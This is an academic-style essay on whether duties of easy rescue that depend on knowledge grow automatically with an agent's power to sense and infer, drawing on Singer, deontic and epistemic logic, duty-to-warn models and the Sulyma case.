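# Whether duties to rescue that depend on knowledge grow automatically with an agent's power to sense and infer

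## The duty to rescue, its knowledge condition, and the argument that it grows with ability

The duty of easy rescue is the duty to prevent serious harm to another person when doing so takes little sacrifice. Nearly everyone accepts it in some form. Usually, a person has the duty only if they know of the danger, and nobody has to go looking for people in danger. These limits keep the duty light, since most people seldom come across a stranger whose life they could save.

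The limits may restrict the duty to rescue much less for an agent that takes in vast amounts of information and reasons well about it. An agent here is anything that can act and have duties, such as a person, a hospital, a company, or perhaps a machine. If such an agent learns of thousands of dangers in the ordinary course of its work, a rule that excuses only the ignorant excuses it from very little. Does its duty to rescue then grow without anyone having decided that it should? This is an ethical question, but the answer also depends on what counts as knowledge and on how the law treats people who should have known.

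### The pond and what it assumes

The standard example comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy.

The stronger version of Singer's general principle requires people to prevent bad things whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weaker version requires them to prevent only very bad things, and only when the sacrifice has no moral significance. Muddying one's clothes has none, so the weaker version is enough to require saving the child in the pond. It is also closer to the duty of easy rescue. In *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, the bioethicists Rulli and Millum (2014) add that the duty of easy rescue is general, meaning that people have it simply because they are moral agents, regardless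 of their jobs or promises.

The duty has four conditions: the danger is serious, the agent knows of it, the agent is able to help, and helping requires little sacrifice. Singer's wording mentions only what is "in our power" and leaves out knowledge, but his example includes it, because the passer-by sees the child. He also notes that the disaster in Bengal had enough publicity that no individual or government could claim to be unaware of it, which would be irrelevant if ignorance made no difference. T. M. Scanlon's version of the principle, which *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* discusses alongside Singer's, applies to people who are "presented with" a situation in which they can help, a phrase that implies they know about it.

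*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* defends a narrower duty than Singer's, one that normally holds only between people who are physically close, though whether distance matters is disputed. On its account, nobody has a prior duty to go where rescues are likely. Someone who arranges his life so as never to meet a person in trouble is "something of a moral louse", but he breaches no duty to the people he might have saved. The paper defends the narrow duty partly because it leaves people mostly free, since few will often find themselves next to someone who needs rescuing. Where rescues are likely, societies tend to hand the job to paid lifeguards and helicopter crews. The duty is therefore light because occasions for rescue are rare, and better sensing could make them common.

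### Uma, Sam and Mary

Three cases in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, 2006) show how the knowledge condition works. In the first, Uma, a physician, does not know that her neighbour Sam is ill, so she has no obligation yet to treat him. In the second, Sam's daughter Ann tells her. Uma now ought to treat Sam, or perhaps call an ambulance or a specialist, even though he is no sicker and she is no more able to help than before. In the third, a patient called Mary is having a heart attack at St. Gibson's hospital. The hospital has an obligation to be aware of her condition at all times and "cannot plead ignorance". If nobody there noticed the heart attack, the hospital has already failed her.

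Uma's duty depends on her actual knowledge, not on what she could or should have known. Besides helping people it already knows are in danger, the hospital has a duty to watch for others. A court may therefore treat it as knowing whatever proper watching would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

Constructive knowledge does not require a duty to watch. Suppose Uma had lain awake hearing Sam vomit through the wall and had never asked herself what the noise meant. She had no duty to listen in on her neighbours, but many people would still say that she should have known, because she already had all the information she needed to work it out. An agent with large stores of data is in that position all the time.

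Rulli and Millum trace the heavier rescue duties of professionals to the history of the profession, an implicit contract with society, and the fact that its members took on the role voluntarily. On their account, institutions owe rescue to a particular population, not to the world at large. The hospital's duty to watch therefore comes from its role, and it covers Mary but not the people asleep across the street. Uma is also a doctor, but nothing in the story makes Sam her patient.

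Pacuit and colleagues base their formal definition of obligation on Uma's case. Roughly, an agent is obligated to do something when it knows that doing it is good. They leave Mary's case out of the model because the hospital owes her procedures that will keep it informed.

### Whether Uma had a duty before she knew

Anyone who holds that Uma has no obligation until Ann arrives takes a side in a long argument about the word "ought". Objectivists think that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, including facts she doesn't know. Perspectivists think it depends on her own perspective, which in most versions means the evidence available to her. We can call the first "ought" fact-relative and the second evidence-relative.

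Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, distinguishes the fact-relative "ought" from the evidence-relative "ought" using the case of Jill, a doctor who can give her patient any of three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best, but Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her supports C. She ought to give A in the fact-relative sense and C in the evidence-relative sense. On a third view, which considers only the agent's beliefs, she ought to give B. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, sets this view aside, partly because it seems to let people escape a duty by not believing an inconvenient truth, however overwhelming their evidence for it.

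Kiesewetter's case against objectivism uses an older version of the story, by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Drug A will very likely relieve the patient's complaint without curing it. One of B and C is a complete cure and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Any responsible doctor would give A. But A is the only drug that Jill can be certain is not the best, so in the fact-relative sense of "ought", she ought to give a drug that it would be reckless to choose. Objectivists answer that Jill ought to give the cure, but that nobody should blame her for giving A. Kiesewetter thinks this reply leaves Jill without guidance when she has to decide. Fox goes further and argues that if objectivism were true, no normative theory could correctly guide anyone's action.

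Perspectivists also face a difficulty that bears on the duty to watch. If Jill's duty depends on the evidence she has, it is hard to explain why she should seek more, or what a better-informed colleague means by telling her that she ought to give drug C. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, say that "ought" has several senses and that each side is right about one of them. Zimmerman finds this unhelpful because Jill has asked which drug to give, and she cannot act on several different answers.

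On the objectivist account, Uma ought to have treated Sam from the moment he fell ill, but her ignorance excused her until Ann's visit. On the perspectivist account, she had no duty until Ann knocked. So for an objectivist, better sensing removes excuses for failing duties the agent already had, rather than creating new duties. This distinction affects the count of duties more than the burden on the agent, because on either view an agent that learns more can be blamed for failing more people.

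Available evidence is a wider category than knowledge. Kiesewetter thinks of it as the facts a person would take into account if she were using her rational capacities appropriately. On that reading, a duty can bind an agent that has the evidence but has not yet drawn the conclusion. An agent with stronger rational capacities may well have more evidence in this sense, even from the same data.

### The growth argument

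Suppose now that Uma also keeps the books for the local pharmacy. She notices from the accounts that Sam, who is diabetic, has not collected any insulin for two months. She has not seen him and nobody has told her anything, but she concludes that he is probably in danger. It seems she ought to call him, which would take a minute. Next suppose that the pharmacy has 40,000 customers and Uma uses software to find such cases. If one customer in a thousand is in serious trouble, she has forty calls to make, though nobody asked her to monitor the town's health.

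In general terms the reasoning, which can be called the growth argument, runs as follows.

1. An agent that knows of a serious danger to someone, and can avert it at modest cost, has a duty to do so.
2. An agent with wide sensing and strong inference learns of many dangers without looking for them.
3. A danger that the agent has inferred triggers the duty just as a danger it has seen would.
4. Such an agent can often avert the dangers it learns of at modest cost.

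Therefore its duties multiply, although nobody has imposed on it a duty to watch.

Premise 1 states the duty of easy rescue with its knowledge condition, and anyone who accepts the verdict about the pond will find it hard to reject. Premise 2 takes the place of the duty to watch. The hospital knows about Mary because it has to watch her, whereas Uma learned about the insulin while doing something else. So the hospital would wrong Mary by switching off her monitor, but Uma would wrong nobody by giving up the bookkeeping, at least on the view that people may avoid places where they would have to rescue someone.

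Premise 3 concerns inferred danger, which the agent works out from other evidence without perceiving it. The original story lends the premise some support. Uma never sees Sam being sick, but concludes that Sam is sick because Ann, who is truthful, says so. Pacuit and colleagues note that how Uma got this information does not matter to her obligation. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, however, treats the direct encounter, in which rescuer and victim recognise each other in those roles, as part of what turns a reason to help into a duty. An agent that infers danger from a line in a ledger has little such encounter with the victim.

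Premise 4 is weak at the word "often", because small efforts add up. One phone call takes almost no effort, but at a minute each, forty calls take most of an hour, and forty thousand take about four months of full-time work. Rulli and Millum find this problem even for people with ordinary powers of observation. In their example, medical researchers in sub-Saharan Africa may have a duty to give cheap antimalarial drugs to a participant who shows symptoms of cerebral malaria, even when their study is about another condition. But the researchers could treat many people outside the study just as cheaply. Rulli and Millum write that one must either accept that rescue duties proliferate or find a principled way to limit them. Duties proliferate in their example because so many people need help, and the growth argument adds that they also proliferate as an agent learns about more of that need.

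### Earlier versions of the thought

Singer made a similar argument about communications. He allowed that it may once have been reasonable to favour the poor of one's own town, because one could judge their needs better and get help to them. But he argued that "instant communication and swift transportation" had changed the situation, since expert observers stationed in famine areas could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could deliver it to someone on his own block. Singer held that this made an important difference to people's moral situation but left the moral principle unchanged. His argument relies largely on relief agencies, which gave distant donors the ability to act. He assumed that donors already knew about the suffering from the news.

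*Philosophers, Historians, and Suffering Strangers* (Flynn 2017) compares this argument with that of the historian Thomas Haskell, who reached a parallel conclusion from historical evidence. Haskell asked why people around the North Atlantic came to feel obliged to abolish slavery only in the late eighteenth century, though many had long thought it an unavoidable evil. He argued that the market economy had trained them to notice the distant effects of their actions, and that new techniques such as mass petitions and boycotts gave them effective ways to oppose slavery. On this account, responsibility, or at least the feeling of it, spread as people gained the means to act.

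Haskell illustrated this with a thought experiment. He and his reader both know that people in Bombay and elsewhere will starve next week. Either of them could sell a car, buy an airline ticket, find one of those people and save their life, yet neither feels responsible enough to go. Haskell argued that people feel bound to act only when the available methods are so ordinary, reliable and easy that failing to use them would be unusual. Flying to Bombay to feed a stranger does not meet that condition. If saving the stranger took only the press of a button, he thought, anyone who refused would be a monster.

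Haskell's thesis supports the growth argument less than it first appears to. It describes what people feel responsible for, which may be more or less than their actual duty. It also concerns people's means to help more than their knowledge, since the reader at the desk knows about the starving all along. Haskell himself insisted that "we always set limits that fall short of our power to intervene". David Brion Davis, the historian whose account of abolition Haskell was attacking, complained that the stranger in the example never suffers because of anything the reader's own government has done. Flynn takes this as a reason to separate appeals to people who can help from appeals to people who are already contributing to the harm. The growth argument covers only the first kind of appeal. An agent that helps cause the dangers it detects has further reasons to act that don't depend on a duty to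 rescue.

The closest precedent is Luciano Floridi's *Information Technologies and the Tragedy of the Good Will* (2006). Floridi, a philosopher of information, imagines a well-meaning agent with limited resources, called the Good Will. "In the past, less information meant less responsibility," he writes, but now the Good Will hears of famines, wars and epidemics in the news every day. His main example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed about a quarter of a million people. In August 2003, *The Economist* had described detectors that could warn of such waves, but no warning system was in place. People all over the world followed the disaster almost as it happened and could do very little. Floridi compares them to Cassandra, who foresaw the fall of Troy but could not prevent it.

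His agent therefore lacks the power to act on what she knows, which premise 4 supplies. Floridi accepts that nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do, so most of what the Good Will learns gives her grief and guilt more than duties she could fulfil. He thinks larger agents, such as states and international organisations, are in a different position, because humanity as a whole could and should have prevented much of the harm the tsunami caused. The growth argument concerns an agent that has both the Good Will's information and the power to use it.

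### What "automatically" could mean

The claim that rescue duties grow automatically can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

"Automatically" can mean that the duties grow without any new moral principle. Premise 1 stays the same but applies to more facts, as Singer thought it did once aid could reach Bengal. This is the most defensible reading, though it conflicts with a narrower account of rescue. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* considers a drone operator who spots someone in peril through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. The article suggests that if such cases became common, people might come to interpret the duty more broadly. That would mean revising the principle, rather than applying the existing one to more facts.

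"Automatically" could also mean that the duties grow without any choice on the agent's part. Uma did not ask Ann to come to the door. But most sensing and inference comes from equipment people chose to install and questions they chose to ask, and an agent may have had a choice about collecting data even if it has no choice once the data are in. People also make such choices in order to know less. Floridi expects the Good Will to be tempted to stay ignorant, for instance by reading only news tailored to her tastes.

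Finally, it can mean that the duties grow in proportion to capability. Floridi comes close to this when he writes that an agent's responsibility tends to be directly proportional to how much information it has, but he lists this as an assumption and does not argue for it. The number of duties equals the number of dangers the agent knows of multiplied by the share it can avert with only modest sacrifice, so duties grow in proportion to knowledge only if that share stays constant. Suppose Uma learns from her pharmacy records that forty people are in danger, and a phone call will help each of them, so she has forty duties. She then gains access to hospital files and learns of another four hundred people dying of untreatable diseases. She now knows of eleven times as many people in danger, but she still has forty calls to make.

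## A formal model of duties that depend on knowledge

The growth argument relies on the idea that an agent "learns of" dangers. *On Knowledge and Obligation* (2012) surveys several ways logicians make that idea exact. The model that Pacuit and colleagues built around Uma is the most useful here because it describes both what an agent can see and what it is obliged to do, so one can widen the agent's view and work out what happens to its obligations.

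### Histories, and what an agent sees of them

The model starts from events. Uma's case has four: Sam vomits, Ann tells Uma, Uma treats Sam, and the clock ticks. A global history is a complete sequence of events, one for each moment. Pacuit and colleagues use "protocol" to mean the set of all histories that could happen. Ann is truthful in this protocol, so her report appears in a history only after Sam has vomited.

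Agents differ in which kinds of event they see. Ann sees all four, but Uma does not see Sam vomit. An agent's local history is the global history with a clock tick in place of every event the agent missed. If Sam vomits at ten o'clock, Uma's local history has a tick at that time, just as it would if nothing had happened.

An agent cannot tell two global histories apart if they give it the same local history. It knows a fact when that fact is true in every history it cannot tell apart from the actual one. At ten o'clock Uma does not know that Sam is ill, because what she has seen fits both histories in which he is ill and histories in which he is well. At eleven Ann tells her that he is ill. Uma still has not seen any vomiting, but every history that contains Ann's report also contains the vomiting, so Uma now knows that Sam is ill.

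Uma's knowledge depends on the protocol as much as on what Ann says. If the protocol included histories in which Ann lied, Uma could hear the same words and still not know that Sam was ill. The protocol contains everything an agent can take for granted about how the world works, which lets the agent infer events it has not seen.

### Good acts and obligatory acts

Next, each history gets a number for how good it is, and only the order of the numbers matters. Pacuit and colleagues say that choosing them is "a job for an ethicist (or perhaps a court)". In their example, a history scores 2 if Sam stays well and Uma leaves him alone, 1 if he falls ill and she treats him, and 0 if he falls ill and she does not. A history in which she embarrasses herself by offering to treat him when he is healthy also scores 1.

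An act is good at a given moment if every best continuation of the history so far includes it. If only some best continuations include it, the act is permitted but not good in this sense. Once Sam has vomited, treating him is good, whether or not Uma has heard.

Under Definition 4.2 in the paper, an agent has an obligation to perform an act when only that agent can perform it and the agent knows that it is good. If K stands for "the agent knows that" and G(a) for "act a is good", the obligation is KG(a). Uma therefore has an obligation to treat Sam only if treating him is good in every history she cannot tell apart from the actual one. If Sam is well in even one of those histories, she has no obligation to treat him.

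"Good" here is close to the objectivists' fact-relative "ought", and KG(a) is one way to formalize a knowledge-triggered duty, which binds an agent only once it knows of the danger. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) covers both objective and subjective "oughts" and, as objectivists do, treats ignorance as an excuse for failing to meet an obligation.

### Why obligations can only increase

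Suppose an agent starts to see a kind of event that it used to miss. It can now distinguish some histories that used to look the same to it, and it can still distinguish all those it could before. The set of histories to check therefore shrinks or stays the same. If an act was good in every history of the larger set, it is good in every history of the smaller one, so the agent keeps all its obligations. It may also gain some, because histories in which an act wasn't good may have dropped out of the set. Pacuit and colleagues make this point about an agent that receives a message, which can gain obligations but not lose them as the set shrinks.

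This proves part of the growth argument. The only change is that the agent sees more. Definition 4.2 stays the same, and there is no new moral principle or duty to watch.

This growth is limited, however. The actual history is always among those the agent has to check, so an agent never has an obligation to do something that is not in fact good. An agent that saw every event would have an obligation to do every good act open to it, and better sensors would give it no further obligations. If nobody on Uma's street is ill, she could watch it day and night without acquiring an obligation to treat anyone.

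### Three houses

A small example shows separately what seeing and inference contribute. A doctor lives on a street with three other houses, A, B and C, each with one occupant. At most one occupant is ill at a time, so there are four possible states: nobody is ill, or the occupant of A, B or C is. Visiting an occupant is good only if they are ill, since a visit disturbs someone who is well. If the doctor can see a house, she knows whether its occupant is ill.

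If she sees none of the houses, she cannot tell the four states apart. No visit is good in all four, so she has no obligation in any of them. If she sees house A, she can recognise the state in which its occupant is ill, and she has an obligation in that state. If she sees A and B, she has an obligation in the two states in which the occupant of one of those houses is ill. When both occupants are well, she cannot tell whether the occupant of C is ill or nobody is, so she has no obligation to visit C.

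If we add the rule that exactly one occupant is always ill, the state in which everyone is well is ruled out and three states remain. If the doctor sees that the occupants of A and B are well, the ill person must be in C, so she has an obligation to go there, although she has never seen inside that house. The table gives the number of states in which she has an obligation.

| Houses the doctor sees | At most one occupant ill (four states) | Exactly one occupant ill (three states) |
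|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 |

The rule has no effect without some observation. A doctor who sees no houses knows that somebody on the street is ill, but she has no obligation to visit anyone in particular. The rule also adds little on a longer street. With a hundred houses and exactly one ill occupant, each house she sees adds one state in which she must visit a particular person, until the ninety-ninth, which adds two. Inference would add far more if the unseen houses were closely tied to the seen ones, for instance if a light in one window always meant illness next door.

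### Perfect reasoners with one thing to do

In the model, the doctor's obligation to visit C is just like her obligation to visit A, because each visit is good in every history she cannot rule out, and Definition 4.2 requires only that. The model therefore assumes premise 3 of the growth argument, that inferred danger triggers a duty just as observed danger does, so it cannot be evidence for that premise. Someone who thinks that a danger inferred from a ledger creates a weaker duty than an observed one would reject the definition.

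The model also assumes that an agent effortlessly knows everything that follows from what it has seen, an idealisation known as logical omniscience. It therefore does not distinguish derivable conclusions, which follow from the agent's data, from derived ones, which somebody has actually drawn. This matters little with three houses, but it is a large assumption for a pharmacy with 40,000 customers. Agents given the same protocol can differ only in what they see, not in how well they reason, so the proof covers growth in obligations through better sensing. For an agent that gets better at reasoning, the model gives only an upper limit, which is the set of obligations the agent would have if it drew every conclusion its data support.

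The table counts states, and in each state the doctor has at most one obligation. Pacuit and colleagues stipulate that only one act is good at any moment, to keep the formalism manageable. The model therefore shows obligations arising in more situations, but not many obligations at once, like Uma's forty phone calls.

Allowing more patients would not fix this. Suppose the occupants of A and B are equally ill, and the doctor can visit one house at a time. Some of the best continuations start with A and others with B, so neither visit is good as a next step, and a doctor who knows everything has no obligation to start with either. Pacuit and colleagues mention a looser reading on which performing an act means performing it eventually. On that reading both visits are good, since every best continuation includes both, and the proof that obligations only increase applies to each visit separately.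 But if she has time to save only one of the two, neither visit belongs to every best continuation, so again she has no obligation to make either one. The model is therefore of little use for an agent that knows of more dangers than it can deal with.

The model doesn't account separately for the burden on the agent either, because Definition 4.2 requires whatever leads to the best history. If the numbers leave out how much a visit burdens the doctor, she has to go however great the burden is. Premise 4, that the agent can often help with only a modest burden, therefore depends on whoever assigns the numbers.

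### Obligations that new information removes

The proof that obligations only increase also requires strict knowledge, which cannot be mistaken. Outside the model, people sometimes lie and instruments sometimes fail. For such cases, Pacuit and colleagues rank histories by plausibility. An agent justifiably believes something if it is true in all the most plausible histories that fit what the agent has seen. The agent has a default obligation to do an act when it justifiably believes that the act is good.

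In one example, Uma is about to inject a hospital patient with a drug, d, which has a better record than the alternative, d′. The patient is allergic to d, which Rebecca, a nurse, knows and Uma does not. In the most plausible histories the patient has no such allergy, so Uma has a default obligation to give d, but not an absolute one, because she cannot completely rule out an allergy. Once Rebecca tells her about the allergy, Uma can rule out every history without it. In the most plausible of the remaining histories, d′ is the right drug, so Uma is now obligated to give d′ instead of d.

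An agent that works from records and sensors will mostly have default obligations, because its evidence rarely rules out every innocent explanation. When Uma notices from the pharmacy's accounts that Sam has not collected his insulin, she has at most a default obligation to call him. If she then learns from another pharmacy's accounts that he has been buying insulin there, the obligation disappears. More evidence adds duties when it reveals real dangers and removes them when it reveals false alarms. The model does not determine which effect is larger.

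### Acting without knowing what is best

Better information can also remove a duty when nobody has made a mistake. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B of a flooding mine. The rescuers do not know which, and have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. All ten miners survive if the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten drown if they block the wrong one, and one drowns if they block neither, whichever shaft the miners are in. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious, on almost any moral view, that the rescuers ought to block neither.

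Definition 4.2 does not imply that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Blocking neither is like giving drug A in Jackson's story of Jill, a safe choice that is certainly not the best one. Blocking shaft A is best only if the miners are there, and likewise for B. The rescuers do not know of any act that it is good, so in the model they have no obligation. This is a serious gap, because rescuers often have to act before they know enough to pick the best option. If we fill it by saying that they ought to block neither, new knowledge can remove obligations as well as add them. When the rescuers learn that the miners are in A, they lose the duty to leave both shafts open and gain a duty to block A.

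*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) fills the gap by basing obligation on expected value. The agent ought to choose the act with the best average outcome across the possibilities it cannot rule out, which the logic treats as equally likely. Blocking one shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

Cignarale also works through a version of the drug case. One drug cures nearly all patients without a certain allergy and none with it, and the other cures 40 per cent of patients, allergic or not. A doctor who does not know whether her patient has the allergy expects the first drug to have a 50 per cent chance of success, and ought to give it. Once a colleague tells her that the patient has the allergy, she ought to give the second. On this account, information changes what an agent ought to do without necessarily adding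 to its duties. The result that obligations only increase therefore depends on a demanding definition, under which an agent has an obligation only when it is certain which act is best.

### Epistemic detachment

Duties are often conditional, as in "if Sam is ill, Uma ought to treat him". Logicians call the step from a conditional duty to an unconditional one detachment. Factual detachment requires only that Sam is ill, while epistemic detachment also requires that Uma knows it. *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) uses a logic with conditional duties of the form "if the agent knows this, that ought to be the case". In this logic, a conditional duty and knowledge of its condition together imply the unconditional duty. When Sam's daughter Ann shouts in the street that he is ill, her announcement removes the states in which he is well from the model, and Uma's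 unconditional duty to see that he is treated follows.

This helps to explain how duties could multiply while the moral principle stays fixed. Uma may have a conditional duty towards each of the pharmacy's customers, but these duties require nothing of her while she knows of no danger. Each danger she learns of can then give her another unconditional duty.

Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt that conditionals about knowledge are enough. People deliberating about the mine naturally accept that "if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A", which doesn't mention what anyone knows. Advice from someone better informed is also a problem, as it was in Jill's case. An adviser who knows the miners are in shaft A may tell the rescuers that they ought to block it. If their duty depended only on what they knew, and they distrusted her and learned nothing from her, her advice would be false.

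Grossi and colleagues also allow duties to disappear. They pool the states that the agent cannot tell apart and ask what is true in the best of them, whereas Pacuit and colleagues check separately whether the act is good in each history. If new information rules out the best states, the best remaining ones may call for something else. In Grossi and colleagues' example, a president knows that a world war has begun but not whether it involves her country. She ought to keep her country out of it. In fact an enemy has already invaded by land, and when she learns this, she ought to send the army instead.

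In the model, a duty is "safe" if no true information can defeat it. One example is the president's duty to protect her civilians. Only safe duties are sure to remain when an agent's sensing improves.

New events can also replace one duty with another. Suppose Driss has promised to be at a party on time but sees a car accident on the way. His duty to call an ambulance overrides his duty to keep the promise. He has a new duty to rescue, but no more unconditional duties than before.

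### Warning others, and what a group knows

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) treats an agent or group as to blame for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent or group knew how to prevent it. A driver who could have avoided a collision by accelerating, but did not know that, is not to blame. Often one agent knows of the danger and another can prevent it. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) extends the definition to two groups. One group is to blame for not warning another if the outcome happened and the first group knew how the second could have prevented it.

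Their example is the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff. In October 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, killed her after telling a university psychiatrist that he intended to. In Naumov and Tao's simplified version, Poddar's depression could have peaked in October or November, and Tarasoff's parents could have taken her away in either month. They had a way to save her but did not know which month to choose. The university knew the depression would peak in October, so it knew which trip would save her. Under the definition, the university is to blame and the parents are not.

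More exactly, the second group must have a single plan that prevents the outcome in every situation the first group cannot tell apart from the actual one. As in the history-based model, a better-informed first group can be to blame in more cases, because the plan has to work in fewer situations.

Naumov and Tao use distributed knowledge, which is roughly what the members of a group would know if they pooled all their information. In the street example, exactly one occupant is always ill. One nurse sees only house A, another sees only house B, and both of those occupants are well. The nurse at A cannot tell whether the ill person is in B or C, and the nurse at B cannot tell whether it is A or C. Their combined information leaves only C. The pair therefore has distributed knowledge that the occupant of C is ill, although nobody has drawn that conclusion and even if the nurses have never met.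 By this standard, a hospital or company with many departments could be to blame as a whole for failing to give warnings that no one in it knew were needed.

Blame also extends to larger groups that include the one to blame. If the university is to blame, so is the group made up of the university and a passer-by who knew nothing. Naumov and Tao consider limiting blame to the smallest group with the relevant knowledge, but "smallest" can be defined in several ways. They leave the limit out because their logic can express each version when needed.

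Their definition states what a group must know to have a duty to warn another group, but it does not require that the first group could have reached the second, or that a warning would have taken little effort. Pacuit and colleagues do make the duty to warn depend on the warning's consequences. Ann has an obligation to tell Uma about her father only because telling her will lead to his treatment. If Ann had good reason to believe that Uma would ignore the news, she would have no obligation to pass it on. To derive Ann's obligation, Pacuit and colleagues assume that all the agents are ethical, that they all know this, that they all know that they know it, and so on.

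## Whether a powerful agent can avoid knowing

According to premise 2 of the growth argument, an agent with wide sensing and strong inference learns of many dangers without looking for them. The formal model makes this seem easier than it is, because its agents draw every conclusion their data support. A real agent can hold evidence of a danger for years without inferring that the danger exists.

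Suppose a parcel company's website has a box where customers can leave notes for the driver. Ruth falls in her kitchen and can reach only a tablet with the website open, so she types, "I've fallen and can't get up, please send help. Flat above the bakery." She isn't expecting a parcel, so no driver opens the note. It goes into an archive with a million others, which staff consult only when a customer complains about a delivery.

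The company's data now stores the fact that somebody has fallen. Ruth left out her address, but it is derivable, because the website recorded which depot the note was for and that depot's records list only one flat above a bakery, at 14 Mill Lane. Suppose an address-tidying program then matches the note to the flat and writes "14 Mill Lane, customer fallen" in a log. The conclusion has now been derived, but nobody who could send help has seen it. It becomes available for action when the log entry appears on the screen of the night manager, who has a telephone. At which of these stages does the company know that someone at 14 Mill Lane needs help?

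### Messages that nobody has read

While the note lies unread, most people would say the company does not know. The US Supreme Court took the same view of unread notices in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee et al. v. Sulyma* (2020). Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the managers of two Intel retirement plans for putting too much money into hedge funds and similar assets. He had six years from the alleged breach to sue, but only three from when he gained "actual knowledge" of it. The managers had sent him notices about the investments more than three years before he sued, and their records showed that he had often visited the website where the notices were posted. He testified that he did not remember reading them.

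The court unanimously held that someone who is unaware of a fact lacks actual knowledge of it, "however close at hand the fact might be". It rejected the managers' argument that Sulyma had the knowledge as soon as he had the notices, since he could have acquired it with reasonable effort. The justices added that even a diligent person would not know the contents of a notice the moment it arrived.

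The case is good evidence of what "actual knowledge" means, but weaker evidence about duties, because it concerned a deadline for suing. The result also depended heavily on the word "actual". Other deadlines in the same statute run from the date when a plaintiff "should have acquired" the knowledge, and under that wording an unread notice may be enough.

Whether the company would at least have constructive knowledge of Ruth's fall depends on what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. At present nobody expects a parcel company to search old delivery notes for injured customers. If a search took one employee five minutes, people might come to expect it, and constructive knowledge would then grow with the company's abilities. But this would in effect be a duty to watch, because nobody at the company has taken in any evidence of the fall. Uma, by contrast, lay awake listening to Sam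 being sick, so she already had the evidence and only had to think about it.

### Logical omniscience

Standard epistemic logic, like the model of Uma's case, assumes logical omniscience, which means that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. If we count the archive and the depot's records as things the company knows, then on this assumption it also knows that somebody at 14 Mill Lane has fallen, although no person or program has put the two records together.

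Jaakko Hintikka identified and named this problem in 1962, as *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* recounts. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, trace it to two features of the standard logic. Agents know every logical truth, and their knowledge obeys the rule

(Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ

where Kφ means that the agent knows φ. If the agent knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then it knows ψ. Applied over and over, the rule gives the agent every consequence of what it knows, however long the chain of reasoning. Anyone who knew a large number would also know its prime factors, which makes the logic useless for studying codes that are safe because attackers cannot factor large numbers.

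The standard logic also implies that if an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it. This matters for blame because a person who knows what she is missing can ask. Nobody at the parcel company has ever wondered whether the customer at 14 Mill Lane is all right, so nothing prompts them to ask.

Halpern and Pucella compare four remedies. One lists the sentences an agent knows. Another allows "impossible worlds" in which contradictions can be true, so that an agent can fail to notice even a logical truth. The other two, awareness and algorithmic knowledge, are more useful for the case of Ruth.

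Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed the logic of awareness in 1988. They call the standard, omniscient kind of knowledge implicit knowledge. An agent knows a sentence φ explicitly (Xφ) exactly when it knows φ implicitly (Kφ) and is aware of φ (Aφ). The company implicitly knows that someone at 14 Mill Lane has fallen, but it doesn't know this explicitly until it is aware of that sentence.

Whether this separates the conclusions an agent has derived from those it could derive depends on how awareness is defined. In many versions of the logic, an agent is aware of a sentence if it is aware of all the basic propositions in it. An agent that grasps "a customer has fallen" and "the note is from 14 Mill Lane" is then aware of every combination of the two, and explicitly knows whichever combinations follow from its data. These versions can describe an agent that lacks a concept, but not one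 that has all the concepts and has never done the reasoning.

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) deals with this by using a logic in which explicit knowledge still requires implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together don't guarantee it. The night manager might be wondering about the flat in Mill Lane while the company's servers hold data that settle the matter, and still not know. Explicit and implicit knowledge coincide only for an agent that is aware of every proposition. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) starts instead from a stored set of beliefs, and does not assume that an agent with two separate beliefs also believes their conjunction. This describes an archive well, where the note and the list of flats are separate entries.

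Algorithmic knowledge comes closest to what "derived" means here. The agent has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows the sentence if the result is "Yes". If the procedure stops too early, it will return "?" for sentences that the agent's data settle.

We cannot determine from any of these logics which conclusions the company has reached. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that each of the four approaches can represent any finite list of known sentences, provided the model may include agents that consider no situation possible. To find out what a company has derived, we have to look at what its staff and machines do.

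### What stronger inference changes

An agent with better inference has a procedure that returns "Yes" more often. But a person or another program still has to ask the question, and there are far too many questions to ask them all. A million notes form about 500 billion pairs, and a computer that compared a million pairs a second would need almost six days to check them. At the same rate, groups of three would take more than 5,000 years. A clever reasoner avoids most of this work by ignoring combinations that are unlikely to matter, but to do so it needs some idea of what matters, and a program that looks for late deliveries will miss Ruth.

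Agents sometimes make inferences without trying to. A driver who opened the note would understand it at once, whether or not he wanted to. A program can do something similar as a by-product of other work. If the company has every note summarised to help plan its routes, "customer has fallen" may appear in a summary even though nobody was looking for emergencies. This would not happen if the program only searched for the words "leave with neighbour". Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for agents that process the full content of their data for their own purposes. Where an agent has to direct its reasoning, greater power makes dangers easier to find but does not by itself lead the agent to find them.

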